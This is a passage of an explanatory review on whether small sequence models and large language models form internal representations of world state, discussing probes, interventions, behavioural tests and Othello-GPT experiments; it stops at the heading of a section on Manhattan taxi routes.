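# Do small sequence models and large language models differ in how they represent the state of the world?

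## What a state representation is and how researchers test for one

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to whatever comes next in a text. This doesn't require the model to keep a record of the situation the text describes, such as where the pieces stand on a chessboard, which corner a taxi has reached, or who in a story has the keys. But such a record would make prediction easier, and since the early 2020s researchers have looked inside models to find out whether learning to predict text is enough to produce one.

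Research results suggest two accounts of how models represent state, and the first comes from small models in closed, artificial settings. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained eight-layer networks only on move lists from variants of the board game Othello. A simple formula applied to a network's internal activity gave the contents of each square. When the researchers edited that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

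The second picture comes from large language models. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues were enough to fix the seating. The researchers then wrote pairs of clue lists that left exactly the same seatings open, and asked after each list whether some further clue was still possible. The answers should match, because both lists carry the same information. GPT-4's answers matched throughout in about a fifth of the 100 sampled cases. The best of the eight, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, reached 53 percent. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far stronger, so these scores are out of date.

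These two experiments suggest that small models keep an orderly internal record of the board, while large ones predict well without a consistent account of the situation. But the experiments differ in almost every respect, so it is hard to tell whether the contrast is real. Unclear terminology makes the comparison harder still. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed and points out that "world model", the usual name for such an internal record, has no precise definition.

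### Sequence models and transformers

A sequence model predicts the next token in a sequence from the tokens before it. A token can be a word or part of a word in text, a move in a game record, or a turn in a taxi route. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. To generate a sequence, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how they work. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers). This vector, called the residual stream, runs through the stack, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from the residual streams of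 earlier tokens. The other part works only on the current token's stream. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into next-token probabilities. The numbers that pass through the network on a given input are its activations, as opposed to its weights, which training has fixed.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of successive steps before it must produce a token. Chain of thought loosens that limit because the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, and each token it writes becomes input for the next step. A model that writes down the board position as it goes has a record of the position in the text, even if its activations don't encode it. This complicates comparisons with a model that outputs only moves.

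### What counts as the state

The state of a situation is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. The deterministic finite automaton is an exact version of this idea from computer science. It consists of a finite set of states $Q$, a finite alphabet of tokens $\Sigma$, a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each state and token, a start state $q_0$, and a set $F$ of accepting states.

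A state contains only the information about the past that affects what can happen next. For example, suppose a lift in a five-storey building starts on floor 1. The tokens are "up" and "down", and the states are the five floors plus a reject state for impossible journeys. "Up" from floor 5 or "down" from floor 1 leads to the reject state, which is permanent. The histories "up" and "up, up, down" both end on floor 2, so any continuation possible after one is possible after the other.

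Vafa and colleagues show that many test domains can be modelled as such automata. In street navigation, the state is the current intersection and the destination. In the seating puzzles, it is the set of arrangements that no clue has yet ruled out. Most of what people write about cannot be modelled this way, and Vafa and colleagues name this restriction as the main limitation of their work.

A state representation is a pattern in a model's activations that carries the state and that the model uses in its predictions. Both halves matter. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn a similar idea into a working definition. A world $W$ produces data $X$ through some process of observation $\alpha$. A network computes a function $f$ from the data to an output $Y$, and one can cut it in the middle, so that $f = f_2 \circ f_1$, with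 $Z$ the space of activations at the cut. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there is a simple function $g$ from $Z$ to $M$ such that

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha,$$

where $\varphi_1$ is an equally plain description of the world itself. For the lift, $\varphi_1$ gives the floor. The condition then requires that some simple formula $g$, usually a linear one, recover the same floor from the activations. In practice the equality need only hold to a good approximation.

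This definition alone is too broad, so Li and colleagues add conditions. They count a world model as *learned* only if no equally simple function computes it directly from the input. The lift fails this condition because its floor is one plus the number of ups minus the number of downs, which is a linear function of the input. Finding the floor inside a network would therefore prove almost nothing. Othello is a better test because a single move can change the colour of many discs. The condition also matters for language models that seem to contain a map of the Earth. A rough map can be recovered linearly from statistics of which words occur together, so more work is needed to show that the network added anything.

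A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can compute it from the output either. A network trained to announce the floor must represent the floor somewhere, so that representation isn't emergent. A world model is *causal* if it helps to determine the output. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network from 2017 that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable, and setting that neuron to different values made the generated text positive or negative. A world model is *local* if it holds only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

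The definition does not depend on correct behaviour. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly by using a table of every possible sequence of moves, but it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. The definition also does not require a simulator. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, "world model" usually means a component that predicts the results of actions. Chawla and colleagues and Li and colleagues both set that sense aside and ask only whether the system represents the current state.

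Two further properties, coherence and robustness, are easy to confuse. A state representation is coherent if it treats histories that lead to the same state alike and histories that lead to different states differently. It is robust if it stays correct, and the network keeps using it, on unusual inputs, long sequences and new tasks. A network might represent the lift's floor correctly for any journey of up to a hundred moves, however the lift got there, but incorrectly for longer ones. Its representation would be coherent within that range but not robust. A network that represented "up" and "up, up, down" as different states, although both lead to the same floor, would have an incoherent representation even if every prediction was legal.

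### Linear probes

Researchers most often test for a state representation by fitting a linear probe. They run a network on many inputs whose true state they know and store the activation vector $x$ at some layer. They then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot x + b$ is, for example, positive when a given square is empty and negative when it is not, and they measure accuracy on new inputs. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the state from information about the input that remains in the activations, even if the network had not.

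Linear probes suit transformers because these networks seem to represent much of their information as directions in activation space. A network can store more such directions than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then overlap, so activating one also slightly activates its neighbours, and a probe may pick up this interference along with the signal.

A failed probe is only weak evidence that a model lacks the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear formula can extract it. In the early Othello work, linear probes did badly until researchers changed how they labelled the squares.

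A successful probe is better evidence, though weaker than it looks, because a probe can also succeed on an untrained network. In a simulation for *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden coordinates through fixed random functions and then through a small untrained network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear formula recovered both coordinates almost perfectly. Trained and untrained networks differed only when the researchers reversed the test and predicted the activations from the coordinates. The coordinates accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in the activations of wide untrained networks, compared with 99 percent in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

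High probe accuracy is consistent with a network organised around the state, but also with one in which the state is just one of countless things a probe could recover. Kutluozen and colleagues worked with simulations and image models, and language models may behave differently. The usual safeguard is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network. When Vafa and colleagues did this with their street-navigation models, accuracy was 10 percent for the untrained copy and above 90 percent for the trained ones, a gap that random features do not explain.

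A comparison with an untrained copy cannot show that the network uses the information a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. For example, in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a language model's last layer identified the right answer in 74 percent of the trials where the model had picked a wrong one, 37 times the rate of chance.

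### Interventions

To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers change it. Suppose $u_2$ and $u_5$ are the directions that stand for floors 2 and 5 of the lift. With the lift on floor 2, one replaces the activation vector $h$ by

$$h - \beta u_2 + \alpha u_5,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the edit, and lets the remaining layers run. If the network relies on this record of the floor, the probability of "up" should collapse, since nothing lies above floor 5. The same edit with a random direction of equal size serves as a control, because almost any large disturbance changes a network's output somehow.

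A variant deletes the representation instead and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They use probes to measure what they call representation construction and deletions to measure predictive use. Measuring these separately is useful because the large language models in their experiments often constructed representations but fell short in using them for prediction.

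Interventions can also mislead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common edits push activations into regions that no natural input reaches. In their simplest example, the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the rim's easternmost point with the second coordinate of its northernmost point gives a new point outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. Such an edit is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it triggers a pathway that never operates on ordinary inputs and happens to produce the answer the experimenter expected.

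In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted normally silent pathways in four language models so that they could know whether each edit worked through one. On a task with gendered pronouns, they used an algorithm that searches for the most effective direction to edit. When the planted pathways were of a readily visible kind, 81 to 100 percent of the algorithm's successful edits worked mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits depended on abnormal activity of individual units. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successes on a grammar task did when the search had to avoid the directions the model normally uses. The risk that an edit works through a silent pathway seems small for plain edits along known directions and larger when an optimiser picks the edit, but Liu and Chen's detector is unreliable when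 every unit stays within its normal range.

An edit can also fail to change a model's output even when the model uses the representation. Li and colleagues note that several layers may read from and write to the same representation in the residual stream, so editing one layer may not be enough. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers of their networks at once.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

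Probes and interventions require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers lack for most of the large general models that companies have deployed to users. Behavioural tests need only the outputs. The simplest measures how often a model's top prediction is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that this test works in the limit, because a model that allows exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history has recovered the automaton completely. A model that is only *nearly* always right may not have recovered it, and they show why with a game they call cumulative Connect-4.

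The board has seven columns and $n$ rows. Players take turns to drop discs into columns, four in a row counts for nothing, and play goes on until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column still has room. Consider a "model" that gives each column a probability of one seventh whatever has happened before. It contains no information about the board at all. Yet it can go wrong only when some column is full. With $n = 1000$ each column has 1,001 possible heights, of which one is full, so the share of states without a full column is

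$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

The guesser names a legal move in more than 99 percent of states.

Different states can be hard to tell apart because they can permit the same next move, and even the same next twenty moves. But according to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, any two distinct states in an automaton with no redundant states differ in some continuation that one accepts and the other does not. That continuation may be long. Floors 2 and 3 of the lift both allow "up" and "down", and the shortest sequence possible from floor 3 but impossible from floor 2 is "down, down". Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that both states accept the interior. They call the continuations that distinguish the states, and have no shorter beginning that already does so, the boundary. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, they count about $8.8 \times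 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves that fail to tell the boards apart, although a sequence of four moves does.

### Compression and distinction

From this idea they derive two tests. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$ and compares the model's boundary with the true one. Write $B$ for the true boundary, the tie-breaking continuations that $q_1$ accepts and $q_2$ does not, and $D$ for the continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

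$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D|}{|B|}.$$

Recall is the share of the real differences between two states that the model captures. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that corresponds to a real difference. When the two states are identical, there is no true boundary, so the compression score measures only precision. A pair of histories that lead to the same state passes if the model does not distinguish between them.

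Recall and compression scores are not very informative without each other. The Connect-4 guesser accepts everything after every history, so $D$ is always empty and its recall is zero. Under the same definitions, it gets a perfect compression score because it never distinguishes between histories and therefore never makes a false distinction.

A trained model gives every token a nonzero probability, so deciding which tokens it "accepts" requires a threshold. Vafa and colleagues used 0.01. To test compression, they sampled 30 continuations after the first history in a pair and checked whether every token in them also exceeded the threshold after the second. The test is strict because a single token below the threshold fails the pair. With 50-token continuations, there are 1,500 tokens to check, and if mismatches occurred independently at a rate of one in 2,000 tokens, more than half of all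 pairs would fail.

The scores also depend on the threshold. For one street-navigation model, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.000001 raised compression from 0.16 to 0.99 and reduced recall on the distinction test from 1.00 to 0.11. The model did not score well on both tests at any threshold, which supports the general verdict, but a compression score is hard to interpret without its threshold.

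A more basic limitation is that a failed test does not show where the fault lies. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied that same model, trained on random routes through Manhattan, and decoded its position from its internal state at the end of each history. In all 146 pairs they examined, both histories decoded to the correct intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The errors arose later, along difficult continuations. The test had detected a lack of robustness, which could easily have been mistaken for incoherence.

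### What "toy versus production" runs together

The Othello and seating-puzzle experiments differ in at least five ways, so the contrast between their results can't be attributed to model size alone.

One difference between small sequence models and large language models is the domain they are trained on. Othello has 64 squares, fixed rules and no hidden information, and Beckmann and Queloz compare work on it to experiments on fruit flies. A network trained only on Othello has few ways to lower its error other than tracking the board. For a general language model, any one game is a tiny part of the training text. The word "toy" accurately describes the domain but not always the model, since the Manhattan model that Beckmann and colleagues analyzed has 1.5 billion parameters.

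Coverage of the training data also affects test results. Random play reaches the same position by many routes and visits positions no expert would allow, whereas records of real games mostly follow common lines of play. The gap between two Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues compared is as large as any between small and large models. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

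A model's size depends on both its depth and its width, which can affect performance differently. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses the Manhattan task to test a network with 48 narrow layers, which has almost the same number of parameters as Vafa and colleagues' smaller model, with 12 wider layers. Adding depth improved performance substantially, while adding width made almost no difference. The newer networks also went through the training data six times, because one pass was generally too few for performance to settle, so the comparison with the earlier model mixes the effects of architecture and amount of training.

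Researchers trained the Othello networks only to predict the next token, but developers also train production models to follow instructions and to solve problems with checkable answers. This extra training may change which internal representations a model uses, or teach it to write the state down in a chain of thought.

The last difference is that researchers usually test small models with probes and interventions, and deployed models with questions. Even tests with the same name differ. The compression test for Manhattan routes uses token probabilities, a threshold and 30 sampled continuations. In the seating puzzles, the researchers had no access to token probabilities, so they let each model reason in writing, asked for a verdict and tried five continuations per pair. A score of 0.50 on the routes and a score of 0.21 on the puzzles are therefore not on the same scale.

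Existing studies vary some of these five factors while holding others fixed, but they seldom vary only one. In Othello, researchers can change the training data while keeping the rules the same, and in chess they can compare specialised and general models on the same game. Work on planetary orbits adds another kind of test, in which researchers train a model on a new task in the same domain and examine what it carries over from its earlier training.

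## Othello: models trained on game records

Othello is a good starting point for comparing small and large models because researchers can vary the model's size, the game's rules and the training data. Two players share an eight-by-eight board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. On each turn, a player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

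A list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board. But a disc can change colour many times, and the only obvious way to find its current colour is to replay the game.

### Training on move lists

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 squares that start empty became one token, so a game became a sequence of at most 60 tokens. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. The network, known as Othello-GPT, has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters.

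One copy of the network learned from 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked legal moves at random. Another learned from 80 percent of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction of the copy trained on synthetic games was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained copy.

Memorising games could not explain this result. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

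### Reading the board

To test whether the network represents the board, researchers trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, only somewhat better than the roughly 27 percent for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7 percent of squares at the network's best layer, or about one square per board, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network.

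*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the successful nonlinear probes might have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same synthetic network but labeled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty".

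Such a small change has a large effect because of how the two kinds of label are related. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc's colour, with black as $+1$, is then

$$c = m \times p.$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ equals their product. A network can therefore store $m$ linearly while a linear probe for $c$ fails. The relative labels also suit the task, since the rules of Othello are the same for both players.

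Part of a probe's accuracy is easy to achieve, because the move list already shows which squares are empty. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes measuring a probe against a floor, which is the accuracy possible from simple inputs, and a ceiling, which is the accuracy possible from the full input. The probe's score is then the share of the gap between them that it recovers. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues provide one simple floor. Guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game is right 62 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 percent for the probe. A floor that also took account of which squares are full would be higher.

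More recent work suggests that the 64 squares share a common code. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced the separate probes with one that assigns a vector $r_s$ to each square and a vector $f_c$ to each label. The probe converts the network's activations into a matrix $B$ and scores each combination as

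$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c.$$

The formula reached 99 percent accuracy with only two dimensions for the labels. One separates empty squares from full ones, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". The evidence for sharing between squares is weaker, because with 64 dimensions for 64 squares the formula could reproduce any set of separate linear probes. The smaller version used for edits still needed 52 dimensions.

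### Editing one square

A short game shows what an edit to the network's record of the board should do. In these studies, a square's letter gives its row and its number gives its column. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black opens with C5, which encloses D5 and turns it black. This leaves White with one disc, on E4, and three legal moves: C4, C6 and E6.

Suppose a researcher now changes the network's record of D5 from "yours" to "mine". In Nanda and colleagues' method, this takes one addition to the residual stream $h$ at the latest move, repeated at each layer:

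$$h' = h + \alpha\, w_{\text{D5, mine}},$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction for that label and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On the edited board, White has discs on D5 and E4. C6 is no longer legal, because the disc it would have captured, on D5, is now White's own. B5, D3 and F5 become legal, because a black disc lies between each of them and D5. C4 and E6 remain legal.

If the network uses its record of D5, its predictions should change from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If the edit does nothing, the predictions will stay the same and contain four errors, one illegal move and three missing legal ones. No real game could produce the edited board, since Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white.

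Li and colleagues ran 2,000 tests of this kind with a more laborious method. They adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new colour, and they repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards. The repetition was needed because later layers could undo an edit. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour of C4, and the change lasted only after further edits. In the half of the tests that used boards reachable by legal play, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without an edit to 0.12 with one. On unreachable boards, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

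Simple addition worked equally well. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when Nanda and colleagues switched a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. Lee and colleagues also changed several squares at once, with almost no errors.

The results on unreachable boards are the most informative, because a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow familiar positions would have no basis for predicting moves there. Because plain addition works, a normally silent pathway is also an unlikely explanation.

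### Local rules and the board

A 2024 account describes the same network differently, as a "bag of heuristics". On this account, Othello-GPT has many narrow rules instead of a compact procedure for playing out a game. Each rule is tied to a few particular squares, and the sum of the rules' effects is usually right.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that work. One neuron in the second layer implements roughly this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often correct, because the opponent's disc on A4 has just captured the discs beside it. But the disc may have captured along another line instead, so that B4 and C4 keep their old colours. Other parts of the network then have to outweigh the mistake.

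A network made of such rules may still have a model of the board. The rule about A4 is itself a way of updating a board, and many of the rules in later layers take a board as their input. Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs that move had turned. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the eight layers, the tree explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity. A typical rule checks whether a particular diagonal makes a particular square legal. Trees that used the probes' readings of the network's internal board did about as well as trees that used the true board.

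They then tested whether the network relies on these neurons. When they replaced the neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but when they deleted the neurons, accuracy dropped sharply. They also switched off only the neurons for one pattern that makes a given square legal. For squares outside the central area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the positions where that pattern applied, compared with 8 percent of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern, but in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so the trees miss part of the mechanism.

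Othello-GPT can therefore use local rules and still represent a usable board. The probes and edits concern what the network represents, while the heuristics concern how it computes and uses that representation. The network is also unlikely to replay the game move by move, because that can take 60 successive updates and, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer would need about 60 layers to do it. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to work out the board from all the moves more or less in parallel.

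The heuristic reading still helps predict where the network will fail, since a sum of approximate rules should be less reliable in unusual or complicated positions. Results from late in the game offer some support. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network sometimes had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common as the game went on, and their probes became less accurate. The network may use shortcuts when few empty squares remain, although edits to its internal representation of the board still worked in the second half of games, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit.

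*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that the same network gives to illegal moves. This total rises through the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58. The measure is stricter than the 0.01 percent error rate, which counts only the cases where the network's top prediction is illegal. Even so, the synthetic network's representation of the board is accurate for most of the game, and the network uses it throughout.

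### Random games and championship games

The network trained on championship games has the same architecture, but it performs very differently on some tests. The first two rows of the table below come from Li and colleagues and the rest from Vafa and colleagues, who tested the same two networks. In the detour tests, the network plays a game, and at each turn the researchers have a fixed chance of replacing its move with another legal one. A random detour is a legal move chosen at random, and an adversarial detour is the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

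| Test | Synthetic games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Squares misread by the best nonlinear probe | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction, recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Valid games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, 1% random detours | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Valid games, 10% random detours | 0.97 | 0.05 |
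| Valid games, 10% adversarial detours | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The older tests already showed that the championship network was worse than the synthetic one. It makes illegal predictions about 500 times as often, and the probe misreads about six squares on each of its boards, compared with one for the synthetic network. Vafa and colleagues write that the two perform similarly on the older tests and differ on the new ones, but they are similar on the older tests only in that both do far better than an untrained network. Still, nobody could have guessed from the older tests that one network would score almost perfectly on compression and the other zero.

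The low scores for compression and distinction may overstate the problem. Both tests count a move as accepted if its probability exceeds 0.01. A network trained on random games should give every legal move the same probability, which is 0.05 even with 20 legal moves, well above the threshold. A network trained on expert games should give terrible moves almost no probability, even if they are legal. Even a perfect imitator of experts would therefore miss many of the legal continuations that distinguish two boards. It would also give many moves probabilities close to the threshold, where a tiny difference between two histories is enough to fail the compression test.

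The detour results are worse, and they do not depend on a threshold. At a detour rate of 1 percent, about 45 percent of 60-move games contain at least one replaced move. Since 34 percent of the championship network's games became invalid, roughly three quarters of the games with a replaced move must have become invalid. A preference for good moves can't explain these failures, because the network went on to choose illegal moves.

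The network had a perfect score without detours, even though it chose illegal moves 5.17 percent of the time in positions from games between people. If it made errors at that rate independently at every turn, only about 4 percent of its games would be valid from start to finish. When the network chooses the moves for both sides, it apparently stays in positions where its predictions are reliable, and one unexpected move is often enough to take it out of them.

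Li and colleagues found another difference by editing each square in the networks' record of the board, one at a time, and measuring how much the probability of the predicted move changed. In the synthetic network, the squares that affected the prediction were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also affected it, which makes sense for a network that learned to predict strategic choices. So the championship network does use some record of the board, but that record is less accurate than the synthetic network's, and its predictions depend on more than the rules.

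Because the two networks share a design and a size, the gap must come from their training. But the synthetic network was trained on well over a hundred times as many games, and those games were also more varied, so the comparison doesn't show whether quantity or variety explains the gap. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) partly test this in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* by training models on different amounts of each kind of data. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch on the full championship set made illegal predictions 5.6 percent of the time. With 200,000 synthetic games, slightly more than in the championship set, the rate was 13.6 percent, and it fell below 0.1 percent only with the full synthetic set of more than 20 million.

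Random games are therefore not better training data at every scale, at least by this measure. However, each model was tested on new games of the kind it was trained on, and championship games may be easier to predict because they follow familiar sequences of moves. Neither study ran the compression and detour tests on networks trained on equal numbers of random and expert games, which would be necessary to separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

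### Larger models on the same game

The board representation does not depend on a particular model size. Singh and colleagues cite work that found a linear representation of the board in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and a clearer one in deeper networks. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The last three have about seven billion parameters each, nearly 300 times as many as Othello-GPT. Yuan and Søgaard trained two versions of each model, one that had already learned from ordinary text and one that had not.

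After training on the full synthetic set, all 14 versions made illegal predictions less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to about 3 to 6 percent. Earlier training on text gave no consistent advantage and often slowed learning. After 200,000 synthetic games, the LLaMA-2 version with text training made illegal predictions 33 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the version without it.

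A large language model can thus learn legal Othello as well as a small specialised one, provided it sees millions of games. The study's evidence on whether the two represent the board in the same way is weaker than its conclusion. Yuan and Søgaard took the final activations of two models on the same games and looked for a linear map between them. After this alignment, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was between 0.69 and 0.97 for the pairs they compared. They take this as stronger evidence than the earlier probes had given that the models learn a representation of the board.

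High similarity shows that two models have learned something in common, but that may not be the state of the board. Both models receive the same moves, so both could represent which squares are occupied and how far the game has progressed without tracking the colour of any disc. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and between 27 and 38 percent of their top predictions on synthetic games were illegal, so what they had in common was not enough to predict legal moves reliably. A comparison between untrained models would help show how much of the similarity comes from the input alone.

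Yuan and Søgaard also examined which squares the models represent as similar. In their examples, the square closest to the predicted move in the model's internal space was also next to it on the board. This suggests the models learned the layout of the board, which never changes. The state is the arrangement of discs on that layout, and neither of these methods reads a disc's colour from the model's internal representations or tests whether changing the represented colour alters the next move. The linear probes and edits that worked on Othello-GPT would show whether the larger models also represent the state.

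### Two sets of rules in one network

Othello-GPT learns only one game, whereas a language model trains on text about many situations that follow different rules. Chawla and colleagues designed *MetaOthello* to introduce some of this variety while keeping the true state known. They trained networks of the same design as Othello-GPT on 40 million game records, half from one game and half from another, without marking which game each record came from.

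They paired ordinary Othello with three variants. In NoMidFlip, a move turns only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line, so it differs from ordinary Othello when a player encloses three or more discs. In DelFlank, enclosed discs disappear, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. Iago keeps the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambles the tokens, so that the token for one square stands for another.

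Because some games allow more legal moves than others, the researchers scored predictions with

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)},$$

where $P$ is the correct distribution over next moves, $Q$ is the network's and $U$ gives every move the same probability. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, so a perfect network scores 1 and a random guesser 0. Every network scored above 0.98 on every game it had learned, and learning a second game cost only about half a percentage point.

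The mixed networks used largely the same board representation across games. For Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the same square and label were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Probes trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes. This held even for DelFlank, where the raw similarity was only about 0.67.

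The probe directions for Iago had almost no similarity to those for ordinary Othello, but a single rotation of the space at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled probes. The researchers then fed the network ordinary Othello games and rotated its activations partway through. When they did this at any layer except the last, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. It had learned the same structure for both games, regardless of which token stood for which square.

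Using one board representation for two games is a problem when the same list of moves is legal in both but leads to different positions. The best prediction is then an average of the predictions for each game, weighted by how likely each game is. If both games are equally likely, a move that is legal in only one of them, where it is one of ten legal moves, should get a probability of 0.05. To predict this, the network needs information about both boards and an estimate of which game is being played.

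In the network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip, the representations of a square differed between the games roughly in proportion to how often the games differed on that square. By the last layer, that frequency explained 95 percent of the variation in how much the representations differed. An estimate of which game was in progress was reliable from the fifth layer on. Chawla and colleagues traced this estimate to a short pathway that starts in the fourth layer and passes through one attention head in the fifth.

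They tested this pathway on move lists that were legal in both games, measuring how the network split its probability between next moves legal only in ordinary Othello and those legal only in NoMidFlip. Before any edit, the Othello moves received 48 percent. Pushing the pathway towards Othello raised their share to 68 percent, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1 percent. A similar edit to a neighbouring attention head had no effect.

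The network handled ambiguity differently with DelFlank. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expect only about 19,500 to still look like ordinary Othello at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. On longer sequences that fit both games, probes recovered the Othello board with about 99 percent accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67 percent, even though the DelFlank probe worked well on typical DelFlank games. Editing the second layer towards DelFlank raised that probe's accuracy to 77 percent. The network seems to treat these sequences as Othello early on, after which its representation of the DelFlank board degrades.

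This pattern is one possible explanation for how a network can represent the board in an orderly way yet behave unreliably elsewhere. The network may represent the state well in situations that were common in training and poorly in equally legal ones that it almost never saw, as the championship network also seems to do. *MetaOthello* covers only pairs of games in equal shares and one size of network, so it is unclear whether a language model divides its capacity among thousands of unequal, overlapping rule systems in the same way.

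## Manhattan taxi routes: a good map used unreliably

A network may fail behavioural tests because it represents the state badly or because it uses a good representation poorly. The Othello experiments could not fully separate these explanations. Street navigation offers better evidence because two groups have studied the same trained networks, one by examining their outputs and the other by examining their activations.

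### Three kinds of route

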